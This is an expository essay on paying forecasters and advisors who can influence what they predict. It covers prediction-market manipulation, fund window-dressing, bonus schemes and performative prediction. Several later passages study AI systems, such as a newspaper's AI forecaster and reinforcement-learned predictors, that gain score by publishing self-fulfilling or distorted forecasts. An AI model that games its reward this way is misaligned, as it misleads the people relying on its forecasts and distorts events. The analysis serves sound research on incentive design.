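On 19 April Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. It did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea, and critics objected that the contracts still depended on a single source. Using the median reading from several stations would have done more to prevent tampering, because somebody would have had to heat more than half of them on the same evening.

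People can also tamper with a result by pressuring the person who reports it. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem, presumably because a contract depended on what he had written.

### Betting on one's own conduct

A person who bets on an event they control can decide the result without tampering with how it is measured. Former congressman George Santos bet that he would not attend the president's State of the Union speech, and prediction-market operators caught him, according to Aspen Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*. Staying home takes almost no effort and guarantees the outcome, so in a case like this the only deterrents are the size of the bet and the penalty.

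An outsider can't easily tell whether such a bet affected the outcome. If Santos had already decided to stay away, he was only trading on inside information, but if he stayed away because of the bet, he changed the outcome. The same report mentions President Trump's teleprompter operator, who profited from the president's prepared remarks. Knowing the text in advance is inside information, but anyone who could also alter a word of it could change the outcome.

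The distinction matters less if a market's operator excludes everyone involved in an event. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, bars political staff from betting on their own races and claims to have blocked dozens of attempts to trade on inside information. But the people who can influence an event often know the most about it, so the market loses some of its best forecasters.

Prediction markets have some protection against people who push a price away from the truth. Kalshi reports that when a trader put more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, the odds moved for only nine seconds. The study is the company's own, but a quick correction is plausible because a wrong price offers a profit to anyone who trades against it. This incentive doesn't protect the market from a trader who is about to make his own bet come true, since nobody can profit by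 betting against him.

### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

In February 2026, Polymarket began trading a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as it was at the start. Traders can influence the outcome by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the period ends. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this in Polymarket's public trading records and in prices on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange.

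Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts with even odds. He buys $1 million of Bitcoin in the last few seconds, which raises his chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. He then sells it at a loss of 0.05 per cent, or $500. The purchase raises his expected payout by $2,000, so he comes out ahead on average. If the price were already far from its starting level, the same purchase would hardly change his chance of winning, and he would lose most of the $500.

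The trading on Binance largely follows this pattern. After the contract's launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50 per cent. The rise was nearly four times as large in periods when the contract was still close to even odds with ten seconds left. Within the next ten seconds, the price reversed by about a quarter in these undecided periods and a tenth in the rest. Buying on news shouldn't cause a reversal, since the news would still be true ten seconds later.

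Dai and colleagues then classified as manipulated the tenth of periods with the most unusual trading in the last ten seconds, about 1,600 periods. When late trading in these periods went against a side that the market gave at least a 90 per cent chance of winning, that side lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for such favourites in normal periods. This comparison shows how much late trading mattered but not why people traded, because any large late order can overturn a result, whatever the motive.

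One innocent explanation is that dealers who had sold contracts were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves. Dai and colleagues argue that a dealer would buy gradually for this purpose, and would have little to protect against when one side was almost certain to win.

Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, as probable manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods. But the researchers picked out the accounts by their profits, without direct evidence of what the owners intended, so some owners may just have been lucky.

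In the researchers' model, manipulation also hurts people who never trade with a manipulator. Once anyone buys the contract, Bitcoin dealers suspect that a late purchase of Bitcoin is meant to influence the result, so they raise the price less in response. An honest buyer of the contract then wins less often. The closing price also becomes a poorer guide to what Bitcoin is worth, because fewer of the late orders come from people with information about its value.

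Polymarket changed the contract in August 2026, after the press reported the study. The contract now compares prices averaged over 60 seconds, so a purchase that affects only the last ten seconds moves the result about a sixth as much. In the example, the purchase would still cost $500 but would be worth about $330.

The late burst of trading largely disappeared after the change, which is hard to explain if traders had some other reason to buy Bitcoin at that moment. Profits for a group of 921 manipulators' accounts also fell, from $7.4 million in the manipulated periods of the 79 days before the change to $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The fall in profits is weaker evidence, because Dai and colleagues chose the accounts for having made money, and a group that had only been lucky would also do worse later.

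A longer contract also seems to reduce tampering. Polymarket's 15-minute contract settled by the same rule as the original five-minute one, but late trading on Binance rose only about 7 per cent, with no detectable effect on the price. Over a longer period, ordinary trading usually moves the price too far from its starting level for one late order to decide the result.

### Share prices on the last day of the quarter

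Fund managers can use the same method on shares they already hold. An American mutual fund values its shares each day at their last traded price. Suppose a fund of $100 million owns $5 million of a small company's shares. If the manager buys another $50,000 worth in the final minutes of the year and pushes the price up by 3 per cent, the fund's reported value rises by about $150,000, or 0.15 per cent. The fund's investors bear the overpayment on the new shares, which is at most about $1,500.

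The price will probably fall back the next day, so the manager has only moved some of the new year's return into the old year. He benefits because savers and journalists may judge him by the calendar-year return, and his bonus may depend on it.

In *Leaning for the Tape*, Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002) looked for this pattern in fund returns and found that funds did unusually well against the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on the last day of a quarter, and unusually badly the next day. The effect was strongest in the last quarter of the year. The inflation added up to about 0.5 per cent a year for funds that held large companies and well over 2 per cent for those that held small ones, whose prices are easier to move. There was little or no effect at the end of other months, when fewer people compare returns.

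The journalist Jason Zweig had noticed the pattern in 1997 and suggested that managers were trying to finish just ahead of the S&P 500. That would have left unusually few funds slightly behind the index at the end of the year and unusually many slightly ahead of it, but Carhart and colleagues found no such distortion. The largest reversals came from the funds with the best records. This fits how savers choose funds, because moving up a few places near the top of the rankings attracts much more money than moving up in the middle. The leaders therefore gain most from a slightly higher price on the last day of December, even though a manager who is behind in June may have reason to gamble.

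Trading records showed a surge of trades and of prices in the last minutes of the quarter, and at the end of the year prices rose most for shares held by the best-performing funds. But a fund can benefit without its manager doing anything if other funds that own the same shares push up the price. The evidence that managers push up prices is therefore stronger than the evidence about which managers do it. Carhart and colleagues concluded that the practice explains at least some of the inflated prices, and noted that regulators consider it illegal.

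Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni, Augustin Landier and Rabih Moussawi reported similar evidence for hedge funds in 2013. The shares that hedge funds held most heavily had an abnormal return of 0.30 per cent on the last day of the quarter and lost 0.25 per cent the next day. Much of that return came in the last minutes of trading, and the pattern was stronger for funds with more to gain from a higher ranking.

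### Managers who forecast their own results

Firms often need forecasts from people who also produce the results. For example, a factory owner has to order steel for next month, and only her production manager knows how many machines the factory can make. If she pays him for an accurate forecast, he can forecast 80, make exactly 80 and collect the full payment, even though the factory could have made 120. If she pays him for beating his forecast, he has even more reason to keep it low.

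Martin Weitzman analysed a solution in 1976, based on a bonus scheme that the Soviet Union had recently introduced for its factories. The manager sets his own target, and his bonus depends on both the target and the output. Suppose he earns 0.4 for each unit by which his target exceeds 100, plus 0.2 for each unit he makes above the target, and loses 0.8 for each unit he falls short.

| His target | Bonus if he makes 100 | Bonus if he makes 120 | Bonus if he makes 140 |
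|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 120 | −8 | 8 | 12 |
| 140 | −16 | 0 | 16 |

If he knows he will make 120, he earns the most by setting a target of 120. He gets 8, compared with 4 for a target of 100 and nothing for a target of 140. He also earns more by making more, whatever target he has set, so he never has a reason to hold back output to match a low forecast. The scheme works with other rates as long as the reward for a higher target lies between the reward for exceeding the target and the penalty for missing it.

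If he isn't sure how much he can make, he will set a cautious target. Raising it by one unit earns him 0.4. But it also costs him 0.2 if he would have exceeded the target anyway, and 0.8 if he falls short. If the chance of falling short is m, he gains on balance

$$0.4 - 0.2(1-m) - 0.8m = 0.2 - 0.6m$$

He keeps raising the target until m reaches one third. The owner therefore gets a target that he expects to miss one month in three, and she can choose different rates if she wants a lower or higher one.

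In 1978 Jacob Gonik described a scheme with the same features, which IBM used for its salespeople in Brazil. Managers asked the salespeople for forecasts and also needed them to sell as much as possible, so the managers had the same problem as the factory owner.

The bonus still gives the production manager some reason to tamper with the measurement. Each extra unit is worth 0.8 below his target but only 0.2 above it. If he is five units over this month and expects to be five short next month, he can record the five extra units a month late, losing 1 this month and gaining 4 the next. This is much like the salesperson who moves sales between months to suit her targets.

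The owner can also ruin the scheme. If he makes 140 and she responds by raising the next year's starting point from 100 to 130, he learns to make less. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Weitzman analysed it in a separate paper in 1980.

### Forecast payments that do not reward sabotage

Under the Weitzman bonus, a better result never reduces the manager's pay. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, ask when payments for forecasts have this property. Their examples are a market on terrorist attacks, which might encourage terrorism, and a firm's internal market on whether it will release a product successfully, which might encourage sabotage. They call a payment scheme "principal-aligned" if it gives nobody a reason to cause such harm.

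The Brier payment is not principal-aligned. Suppose the owner has started building project A and asks her foreman for the chance that it will succeed. She pays him €20,000 minus €20,000 times the squared gap between his forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If he honestly says 10 per cent, he gets €3,800 if the project succeeds and €19,800 if it fails. He therefore gains €16,000 if it fails, and because he works next to the machines, he could sabotage it.

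She can fix this by paying him a €20,000 bonus if the project succeeds, whatever he forecast. He would then get €23,800 for a success and still €19,800 for a failure. The bonus doesn't depend on his forecast, so he still does best by forecasting honestly. If he forecasts a chance of success p, success pays him €40,000 × p more than failure, so failure never pays him more than success.

Every proper scoring rule has an underlying curve, G. For a forecast of p, the curve's slope, G′(p), is how much more the rule pays for a success than for a failure. If the client prefers success, the rule is principal-aligned when the curve never slopes downwards. The ordinary Brier curve slopes downwards below 50 per cent, and the extra payment tilts the whole curve enough to remove the downward slope.

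Tilting the curve costs the owner money. A foreman who believes the chance is 90 per cent would now receive €36,200 on average, up from €18,200. The owner could instead shrink all the payments until sabotage was no longer worth the trouble, but this would equally reduce the foreman's incentive to find anything out.

Shi and colleagues show that the cost of a principal-aligned scheme grows with the number of forecasters. In the worst case, it costs the client more than another scheme would by a factor proportional to that number. Ordinary prediction mechanisms can be cheap because traders largely pay one another. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes a market in which each trader receives the score for his own forecast and pays the score for the one he replaces. The sponsor's total loss is capped, however many people take part.

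If scores are worth €20,000 per unit, a trader in that market who lowers the forecast for project A from 70 to 40 per cent gains €6,600 if the project fails and loses €5,400 if it succeeds. To remove his interest in failure, somebody has to promise him €12,000 for a success. If another trader made that promise, that trader would have a reason to want the project to fail, so the owner has to pay. She may have to make a similar promise to everyone who could sabotage the project, and these promises don't cancel out.

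Shi and colleagues find a similar result when the organiser is uncertain what the client wants, or when the forecasters can take only certain actions. A firm might pay less by inviting only people who can't affect the launch, but the engineers who can are usually the first to know it will be late.

### Fees for the people who report the result

Auditors and expert witnesses can tamper with a result more easily than someone who needs a hairdryer to do it. A company's shareholders learn its profits from accounts that an auditor has approved, and a court may learn the cause of an accident from an engineer's testimony. To change the measurement, the auditor or engineer only has to state a different opinion. Both use a lot of judgment, so a dishonest opinion can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. In the tampering condition, c is close to zero and d is small, so the payment is the easiest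 term to control.

Under American securities rules, an accountant is no longer independent if he provides any service to an audit client for a contingent fee, whether the service is the audit itself or other work such as tax advice. A fee is contingent if the client owes it only if the work produces a specified finding or result, or if its amount depends on that finding or result. The ban reflects a principle in the introduction to the rules, that regulators should consider whether an arrangement creates a mutual or conflicting interest between the accountant and the client. An auditor who earns more when the client does well shares the client's interest in good figures. The American accounting profession's code has a similar ban and also forbids members to prepare tax returns for a contingent fee.

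The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct forbid lawyers to offer a witness any inducement that the law prohibits. According to the commentary, the common law of most states makes it improper to pay an expert witness a contingent fee. The usual reason is that an expert who gets paid only if one side wins has a motive to shade his testimony. The lawyer who hires him, by contrast, can often take a third of the damages, because everyone in court knows that the lawyer is arguing for one side and the judge or jury decides.

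The English Court of Appeal made the same distinction in 2002, in a case brought by Spanish fishing companies against the British government. The accountants Grant Thornton had helped the companies prepare their claims in return for 8 per cent of the compensation. The court allowed the fee, partly because independent experts had given the evidence and Grant Thornton had only supported their work. It said a court would very rarely accept an expert witness paid this way.

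The factory owner can divide the work in the same way. A consultant who earns a fifth of the savings can advise her and even run the plan, but someone on a flat fee should calculate the savings. That person still may not be fully independent, because he may hope that whoever chose him will hire him again.

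## Forecasts and recommendations that change what happens

An advisor can change the outcome that determines his pay just by speaking, because people act on what he says. Readers of a published forecast may behave in ways that make the event more likely, and a client may drop one project for another on his advice. Either effect can make a dishonest forecast pay better than an honest one, even under a proper scoring rule.

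Suppose a trade association pays a forecaster to publish the chance of a steel shortage next spring. Manufacturers who read a high number order early, which empties the warehouses and makes a shortage more likely. If he publishes the probability p, the true chance becomes

$$f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p$$

The chance is 36 per cent if he calls a shortage impossible and 76 per cent if he calls it certain. Only a forecast of 60 per cent is still true after he publishes it, and its expected Brier loss is 0.24. If he publishes 80 per cent instead, the chance rises to 68 per cent and his expected loss is

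$$(0.80-0.68)^2 + 0.68 \times 0.32 = 0.0144 + 0.2176 = 0.232$$

This forecast has the lowest expected loss, so it pays him the most, even though he knows it is 12 percentage points too high. At €20,000 per unit of Brier score, it earns him an extra €160 on average. It also makes a shortage eight percentage points more likely.

The loss has two parts, the squared error and the unpredictability of the event, q(1 − q), where q is now the chance of the event after publication. If he moves his forecast from 60 to 61 per cent, the error adds only 0.00004 to his loss, while the event becomes more predictable, which subtracts 0.0008. A small first step away from honesty therefore lowers his loss.

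An advisor who is paid for accuracy earns more by making events more predictable if three conditions hold. What he says must be able to push the chance of an event towards 0 or 100 per cent. The error he has to accept in order to do this must reduce his pay by less than the push raises it. And the client must not adjust his pay for how hard the event was to predict.

### Forecasts that stay true once published

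Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They use this as their standard of honesty because a client can rely on such a forecast. They show that no strictly proper scoring rule always makes a fixed point the best-paid report, even when only one fixed point exists. They also show that if the effect of forecasts on events is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-paid report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Under the Brier score, exceptions require a coincidence, such as a fixed point at exactly 50 per cent, where a small change in the event's probability makes no difference to its predictability.

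An event can also have several fixed points. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

If the forecaster publishes a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, the event's probability will match it. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 at 60 per cent and 0.09 at either 10 or 90, so a forecaster who reports honestly and cares only about the score would be indifferent between 10 and 90 per cent, even though the difference matters to the bank's customers.

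If the system can report any probability, it gets the lowest expected loss by forecasting a run at 100 per cent. The chance of a run is then 94.6 per cent, and the expected loss is 0.054. The best low forecast is about 3 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.078. In this example, rewarding accuracy therefore gives the newspaper's system an incentive to announce that a bank run is certain.

Other events have no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give the example of policymakers who impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 infections above 50 per cent. If distancing prevents the infections and doing nothing lets them happen, a forecast above 50 per cent proves too high and any other forecast proves too low. At least one fixed point exists if the chance of the event changes smoothly with the forecast, without a sudden jump like this one.

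### What a different scoring rule can repair

The size of the falsehood depends on how strongly the forecast moves the event and on the shape of the scoring rule. Let G(p) again be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p. Unless the best report is 0 or 100 per cent, it satisfies

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

The left side is the gap between the report and the truth. On the right, f′ is the influence of the forecast, which is 0.4 in the steel example. Under the Brier rule the fraction equals p − ½, so at a report of 80 per cent the gap is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 points. The gap can't exceed half the influence, which is 20 points here. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases that reach this limit whenever the influence is 0.5 or less.

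The logarithmic rule does better in the steel example. Under this rule, the forecaster earns the most by reporting about 73 per cent, which makes the true chance 65 per cent. With an influence of 0.4, the gap between the report and the true chance is never more than about 9 points.

To shrink the gap further, the client needs a curve that bends sharply compared with its slope, such as an exponential. With a slope of e⁴⁰ᵖ, the fraction is 1/40 everywhere, so the steel forecaster would be at most one point off. But the rule then penalises a small error at 75 per cent almost 500 million times as heavily as the same error at 25 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that it worsens exponentially as the client asks for more accuracy. They point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near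 two-thirds but only a few cents for accuracy near one-half. An AI system trained with such a rule might predict much worse in the range where errors are barely penalised.

Even this remedy fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as no shortage, a mild one and a severe one. For any given influence, there is some error that no proper rule can exclude, and when the influence is small, that error grows at least in proportion to it.

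Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five outcomes, using the Brier score and 948 randomly generated ways in which a forecast could affect events. The average distance between the best-paid forecast and the truth was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. This suggests that the steel example is not unusual, but the simulated worlds were simple and the effects of forecasts in them were arbitrary, so the figure is not an estimate of how far off a real forecaster would be.

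### Auditing the forecaster

A client can also punish a forecaster for exaggerating. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies an expert who earns a proper score but risks failing an audit, and whose expected penalty grows as his report moves away from the honest one. The steel example is a special case of one version of the model, in which the event's probability moves towards the forecast.

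Suppose the expected penalty rises with the square of the exaggeration. If it is €640 for an exaggeration of 20 points, the steel forecaster publishes 64 per cent instead of 80. If it is €3,040 for the same exaggeration, he publishes 61 per cent. Some exaggeration remains however high the association sets the penalty, because the gain from a very small exaggeration exceeds its expected penalty.

The exaggeration disappears if the association stops paying for accuracy. Chan shows that under a fixed salary combined with the audit, the forecaster does best by reporting honestly, because he can then affect his income only through the audit. This is process-based pay, and it depends on an auditor who can tell what the forecast should have been. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

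In Chan's other version, confident forecasts make an event less predictable. For example, voters who read that their candidate is almost certain to win may stay at home. The forecaster then biases his report towards 50 per cent. A client who doesn't know how people react to forecasts can't tell the direction of the bias, so she can't correct for it. Chan also found that no single scoring rule produced the most honest reports in every case.

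### Procedures that lead to a fixed point

The steel forecaster publishes 80 per cent because he takes account of his own influence. A forecaster who treated the chance of a shortage as independent of his forecast, and tried only to match it, would end up at 60 per cent. Suppose this second forecaster publishes 50 per cent, learns that the true chance was 56, and publishes 56 next time. If he continues in this way, his next forecasts will be 58.4 and 59.4, and they will keep approaching 60.

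Some ways of training an AI system have the same effect. In ordinary training on past outcomes, the system makes a forecast, the event happens or doesn't, and the procedure adjusts the system so that its forecast would have been closer to that outcome. The adjustment doesn't account for how a different forecast might have changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this kind of procedure settles at a fixed point.

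A procedure that tries out different forecasts and reinforces those that scored well does take account of a forecast's effect on events, and would lead to a forecast of 80 per cent in the steel example. Several common methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, work this way. Developers can also reintroduce the incentive to influence events without noticing. If they run many training procedures and keep the one with the highest total score, they favour any procedure that learned to exert such influence.

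The distinction also matters when a client judges a forecaster by regret, meaning how much better he could have scored with other forecasts. If she holds events fixed, his regret is small in the long run exactly when his errors are small. But if she also counts how other forecasts would have changed events, he has no regret only when he publishes the highest-scoring false forecast.

Prediction market prices come close to fixed points if each trader is small. Traders who can barely move the price also have little influence on the event, so they trade on what they believe. The result does not cover a trader whose position is large enough to move the price and profit from its effect on the event.

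None of these procedures selects good fixed points over bad ones. In the bank example, a forecaster who keeps revising his forecast to match the chance that his last one produced ends at 10 per cent if he starts below 60, and at 90 per cent if he starts above it. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a forecaster who picks the fixed point to improve his score, and suggest using such a system only where the sole fixed point is desirable. They also warn that training may not converge, and that a trained system may pursue some other goal in new situations.

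### Asking for a forecast of each option

If a forecast affects an event only by changing somebody's decision, the client can ask what would happen under each decision. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster can predict many infections without distancing and few with it, and the policymakers' reaction doesn't make either prediction false. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures for several levels of emissions.

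Boeken and colleagues show that this approach guarantees a correct forecast only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision. If a confident forecast for project A also encouraged the factory owner's sales staff, A's chance of success would still depend on the forecast after the owner had chosen A.

Conditional forecasts bring back the problem with projects A and B, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of success and B only 5 per cent, and the owner builds whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports honestly, she builds A and his expected Brier loss is 0.24. If he reports 4 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B, she builds B and his expected loss is 0.0475. At €20,000 per unit of loss, on average the lie earns him an extra €3,850 and costs her €550,000.

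Here the forecaster makes the world more predictable, and the false part of his report doesn't lower his score. The steel forecaster had to accept an error of 12 points on the event that the association scored. The owner's forecaster is 56 points off on A, but the owner never builds A, and his forecast for B is exactly right. If he did this for years, his record would show excellent accuracy.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules fail in general when a forecast can influence which option someone picks. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found a related limit in 2010. If the client always picks the option that looks best, no payment can make honesty strictly better than lying for the forecaster when it comes to the options she rejects. At most, the payment can ensure that the forecaster gains nothing by lying about them.

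### Choosing at random

A client can test every forecast if she sometimes picks an option that looks worse. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues propose giving every option some probability of being chosen, then dividing the forecast's score by the probability of the option that was chosen.

Suppose the owner builds the product with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other product 1% of the time. She divides the loss by 0.99 when she builds the first and by 0.01 when she builds the second. According to *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), this method works because the expected score no longer depends on how likely she is to choose each action.

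The forecaster's expected loss is then the sum of his losses on A and B. If he is honest, that is 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29. If he says 4 per cent for A, his expected loss on A is 0.55 and the total is 0.60. He can no longer avoid being scored on a false forecast for A by steering her away from A.

This requires the owner to build the wrong product one time in 100, which costs her €5,500 on average. She has to go through with it even after learning that B will almost certainly fail, and the forecaster has to believe that she will go through with it.

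The payments are awkward too. If she builds B because of the random choice and it succeeds, an honest forecaster who gave it a 5 per cent chance has a loss of 0.9025 divided by 0.01, or about 90. At €20,000 per unit, he would owe €1.8 million. To keep his largest loss to €20,000, she would have to pay about €200 per unit, and a day of phone calls that cut his loss by 0.01 would earn him only €2. If she chose at random less often, she would build fewer bad products but would have to shrink the payments further.

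### Removing the reward for easy questions

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the event's unpredictability from the score, so that the forecaster loses money only for his errors. The client doesn't know how unpredictable the event was, but she can estimate it if she sees several outcomes under the same forecast.

Suppose the owner can try product A in ten similar towns before she commits to it. If a share r of n trials succeeds and the forecast was p, the corrected loss is

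$$(r-p)^2 - \frac{r(1-r)}{n-1}$$

With six successes, the loss is −0.027 for a forecast of 60 per cent and −0.017 for a forecast of 50 per cent. The subtraction removes the part of the first term that comes from luck, so the corrected loss, averaged over many sets of trials, equals the squared error. An honest forecaster therefore has an average loss of zero, whether or not the product is predictable.

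He therefore gains nothing by steering the owner to B, but he also loses nothing if she never tests A. The correction works better for the steel forecaster, who would have an average loss of zero only if he published 60 per cent. But the association sees only one outcome each spring, and the formula needs at least two.

Competition can remove the reward for easy questions without repeated trials. In Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), forecasters play a zero-sum game. Suppose the owner hires two forecasters who know the same facts and pays each his own score minus the other's. If both steer her to B, both score well but each is paid nothing, the same as if both had been honest about A.

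If only one of them lies and she averages their reports, her forecast for A is 32 per cent, which is still higher than B's. She builds A, and the liar expects to pay his rival €6,272 for having said 4 per cent. If both were planning to lie, either could expect to collect that sum by telling the truth instead.

*Joint Scoring Rules* shows that with several forecasters, the owner can also get honest forecasts for more than one option while limiting the random choice to options she would be willing to pick if she knew the truth. She would therefore never have to build B just to keep the forecasts honest.

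### Giving the advisor a share in the decision

If the owner wants a good recommendation more than a full set of forecasts, she can pay the advisor based on how well the chosen project turns out. Othman and Sandholm, and later Oesterheld and Conitzer, showed that payments for forecasts that guide decisions have to follow what the decision maker values.

One such payment is the foreman's contract from the sabotage example, a Brier payment plus €20,000 for a success. It also works for an advisor who can influence the choice of project.

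| Advisor's expected pay | He is honest and she builds A | He says 4% for A and she builds B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier payment, up to €20,000 | €15,200 | €19,050 |
| The same, plus €20,000 for a success | €27,200 | €20,050 |
| 2 per cent of the profit | €12,000 | €1,000 |

A plain share of the profit gives the advisor a reason to want the better project, but not to state its chance of success correctly. He earns the same from project A whether he says 60 per cent or 90. The Brier payment with the success bonus rewards him for choosing the better project and for stating its chance correctly.

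Oesterheld and Conitzer describe all proper payments of this kind as giving or selling the advisor shares in the owner's project. Suppose the owner offers the advisor 100 shares in whichever project he recommends. Each share pays €100 if the project succeeds, and the prices run from €1 for the first share to €100 for the last. He buys every share that costs less than he thinks it is worth, so he buys about 60 if he recommends A and about 5 if he recommends B. She can infer from the number he buys how likely he thinks the project is to succeed. He expects a profit of about €1,770 on A and €10 on B, so he recommends A.

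With shares, the owner learns only a project's average value. If A might earn nothing, €1 million or €3 million, she doesn't learn how likely each result is. If she also strictly rewards honesty about those probabilities, she will sometimes give the advisor a reason to recommend the wrong project, because paying for detailed accuracy again favours predictable projects.

Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem when a client knows that her options differ in value by at least some minimum amount. If A and B differ by at least €100,000, an advisor with a 2 per cent share loses at least €2,000 by recommending the worse one. She can then also pay him between zero and €2,000 depending on how accurate his forecast for the chosen project is, because he could never gain more by recommending a more predictable project than he would lose on his share. This suits choices such as whether to launch a bold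 marketing campaign, where success and failure differ greatly in value. It is less useful when the options are close in value or she has no idea how they compare.

Any share in the result also has the usual costs of result pay, including the luck that the advisor has to bear.

### Advisors with a stake of their own

An advisor may care about a decision for reasons other than his fee. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to predict rain.

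The factory owner's decision about steel works the same way. She stockpiles if the chance of a tariff is above 50 per cent. Suppose the forecaster believes it is 45 per cent but will receive €1,000 from a steel merchant if she stockpiles. At €20,000 per unit of Brier score, saying slightly more than 50 per cent costs him only about €50. He would tell this lie whenever he believed the chance was above about 28 per cent. At that level, needless stockpiling costs the owner €22,000 on average.

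Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the forecaster's private benefit from his pay. The owner uses an ordinary Brier payment and deducts €1,000 if she stockpiles. The deduction cancels his commission, leaving him with a proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honest reporting optimal for such a forecaster is a proper score minus his stake in the decision. The owner doesn't have to tell him when she would stockpile, as long as she promises the deduction and he can check what she did.

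This case is easier than the choice between A and B, because the owner's decision doesn't affect whether the tariff comes, and she will see the result whatever she decides.

The deduction may make the forecaster refuse the job. If he expects the owner to stockpile anyway, he can say nothing and keep the commission. To ensure he takes part, she may have to pay him €1,000 extra when she doesn't stockpile, instead of deducting €1,000 when she does. In the worst case, she has to offer as much as the largest difference her decision could make to him. Boutilier therefore advises choosing experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are similar to the client's, or employees whose managers can require them to forecast.

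The client also has to know the stake. The owner can't deduct a commission she has never heard about, but the remedy still helps if she knows roughly how large it is. Boutilier proves that an expert can then gain at most twice the client's uncertainty about the stakes by lying, and that this limit is lower if the client estimates all the stakes in the same way.

Suppose she knows only that the commission is between €800 and €1,200, and deducts €1,000. The forecaster then has at most €200 to gain from a lie, so he will mislead her only if he believes the chance is within 10 points of her threshold. The most she can lose falls from about €22,000 to €10,000. She can reduce this loss further by using a scoring rule that penalises errors most heavily around 50 per cent, where a small lie can change her decision.

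## Paying for the judged quality of advice

Under process-based pay, a client sets the advisor's pay before the events in question happen, so the pay gives the advisor no reason to heat a sensor, sabotage a launch or publish a forecast that brings about the event it describes. But the advisor's income now depends on a particular person's opinion of his work, which he can often influence more easily than he could influence events.

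The person judging the advice may use a checklist. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list the eight standards that a 2007 directive set for American intelligence analysts. Analysts should describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, argue logically, explain any change from earlier assessments, and show why the subject matters to national security. The last standard is accuracy, with the caveat that it is sometimes hard to establish.

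The factory owner could let an expert choose the standards, like the retired engineer who sets a fee of up to €20,000. A consultancy could have colleagues rate one another's reports. Or the client could pay only if she accepts the recommendation, in which case she judges the advice herself.

All these methods work for a forecast about 2060, which nobody can score for decades. They can also reduce the effect of luck. When the owner couldn't tell whether she had hired an expert or someone who tossed a coin, one successful product raised her confidence that he was an expert from 50 to 63 per cent. If the engineer can tell the two apart four times in five by reading their reports, a good review raises her confidence to 80 per cent. She would need three successful products in a row to become that confident.

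### Telling reviewers what they already believe

A reviewer who can't see the right answer often has only his own opinion to compare the advice with. Suppose the consultant estimates how much a new furnace would save, and the engineer pays him more the closer his figure is to the engineer's own rough estimate. If the consultant knows nothing about that estimate, he does best to research the furnace and report what he finds.

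Now suppose his research points to savings of €90,000 a year, but he hears from a former colleague that the engineer expects about €30,000. Let u be the variance of the error in his research, w the variance of the error in the engineer's opinion, and g the variance of the error in the rumour about that opinion. If he has no other information, his best estimate of the true savings gives the rumour a weight of

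$$\frac{u}{u+w+g}$$

but his best guess of the engineer's opinion gives it a weight of

$$\frac{u+w}{u+w+g}$$

If the three variances are equal, he believes the furnace would save €70,000 but reports €50,000. If he knows the engineer's opinion exactly, he repeats it.

The rumour also gives him less reason to do research. Lowering u by one unit reduces his expected squared distance from the engineer's opinion by one unit when there is no rumour, but by only g²/(u + w + g)² when there is one, which is one ninth of a unit in this example.

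Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this conformity to the firm's need to motivate workers. A worker on a flat wage has no reason to feign agreement with his supervisor, but he also has no reason to research anything. Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to forgo incentive pay so that its workers report honestly. Workers' desire to conform also makes firms more likely to centralise decisions.

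The model suggests that a boss should hide his opinion until the work is finished. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that a boss's own superiors judge him by whether his subordinates agree with him, so he gains by making sure they know what to say. Similarly, if the engineer hopes that the owner will hire him again, he might reward reports that agree with her, and a consultant would then do well to study her opinions instead of the engineer's.

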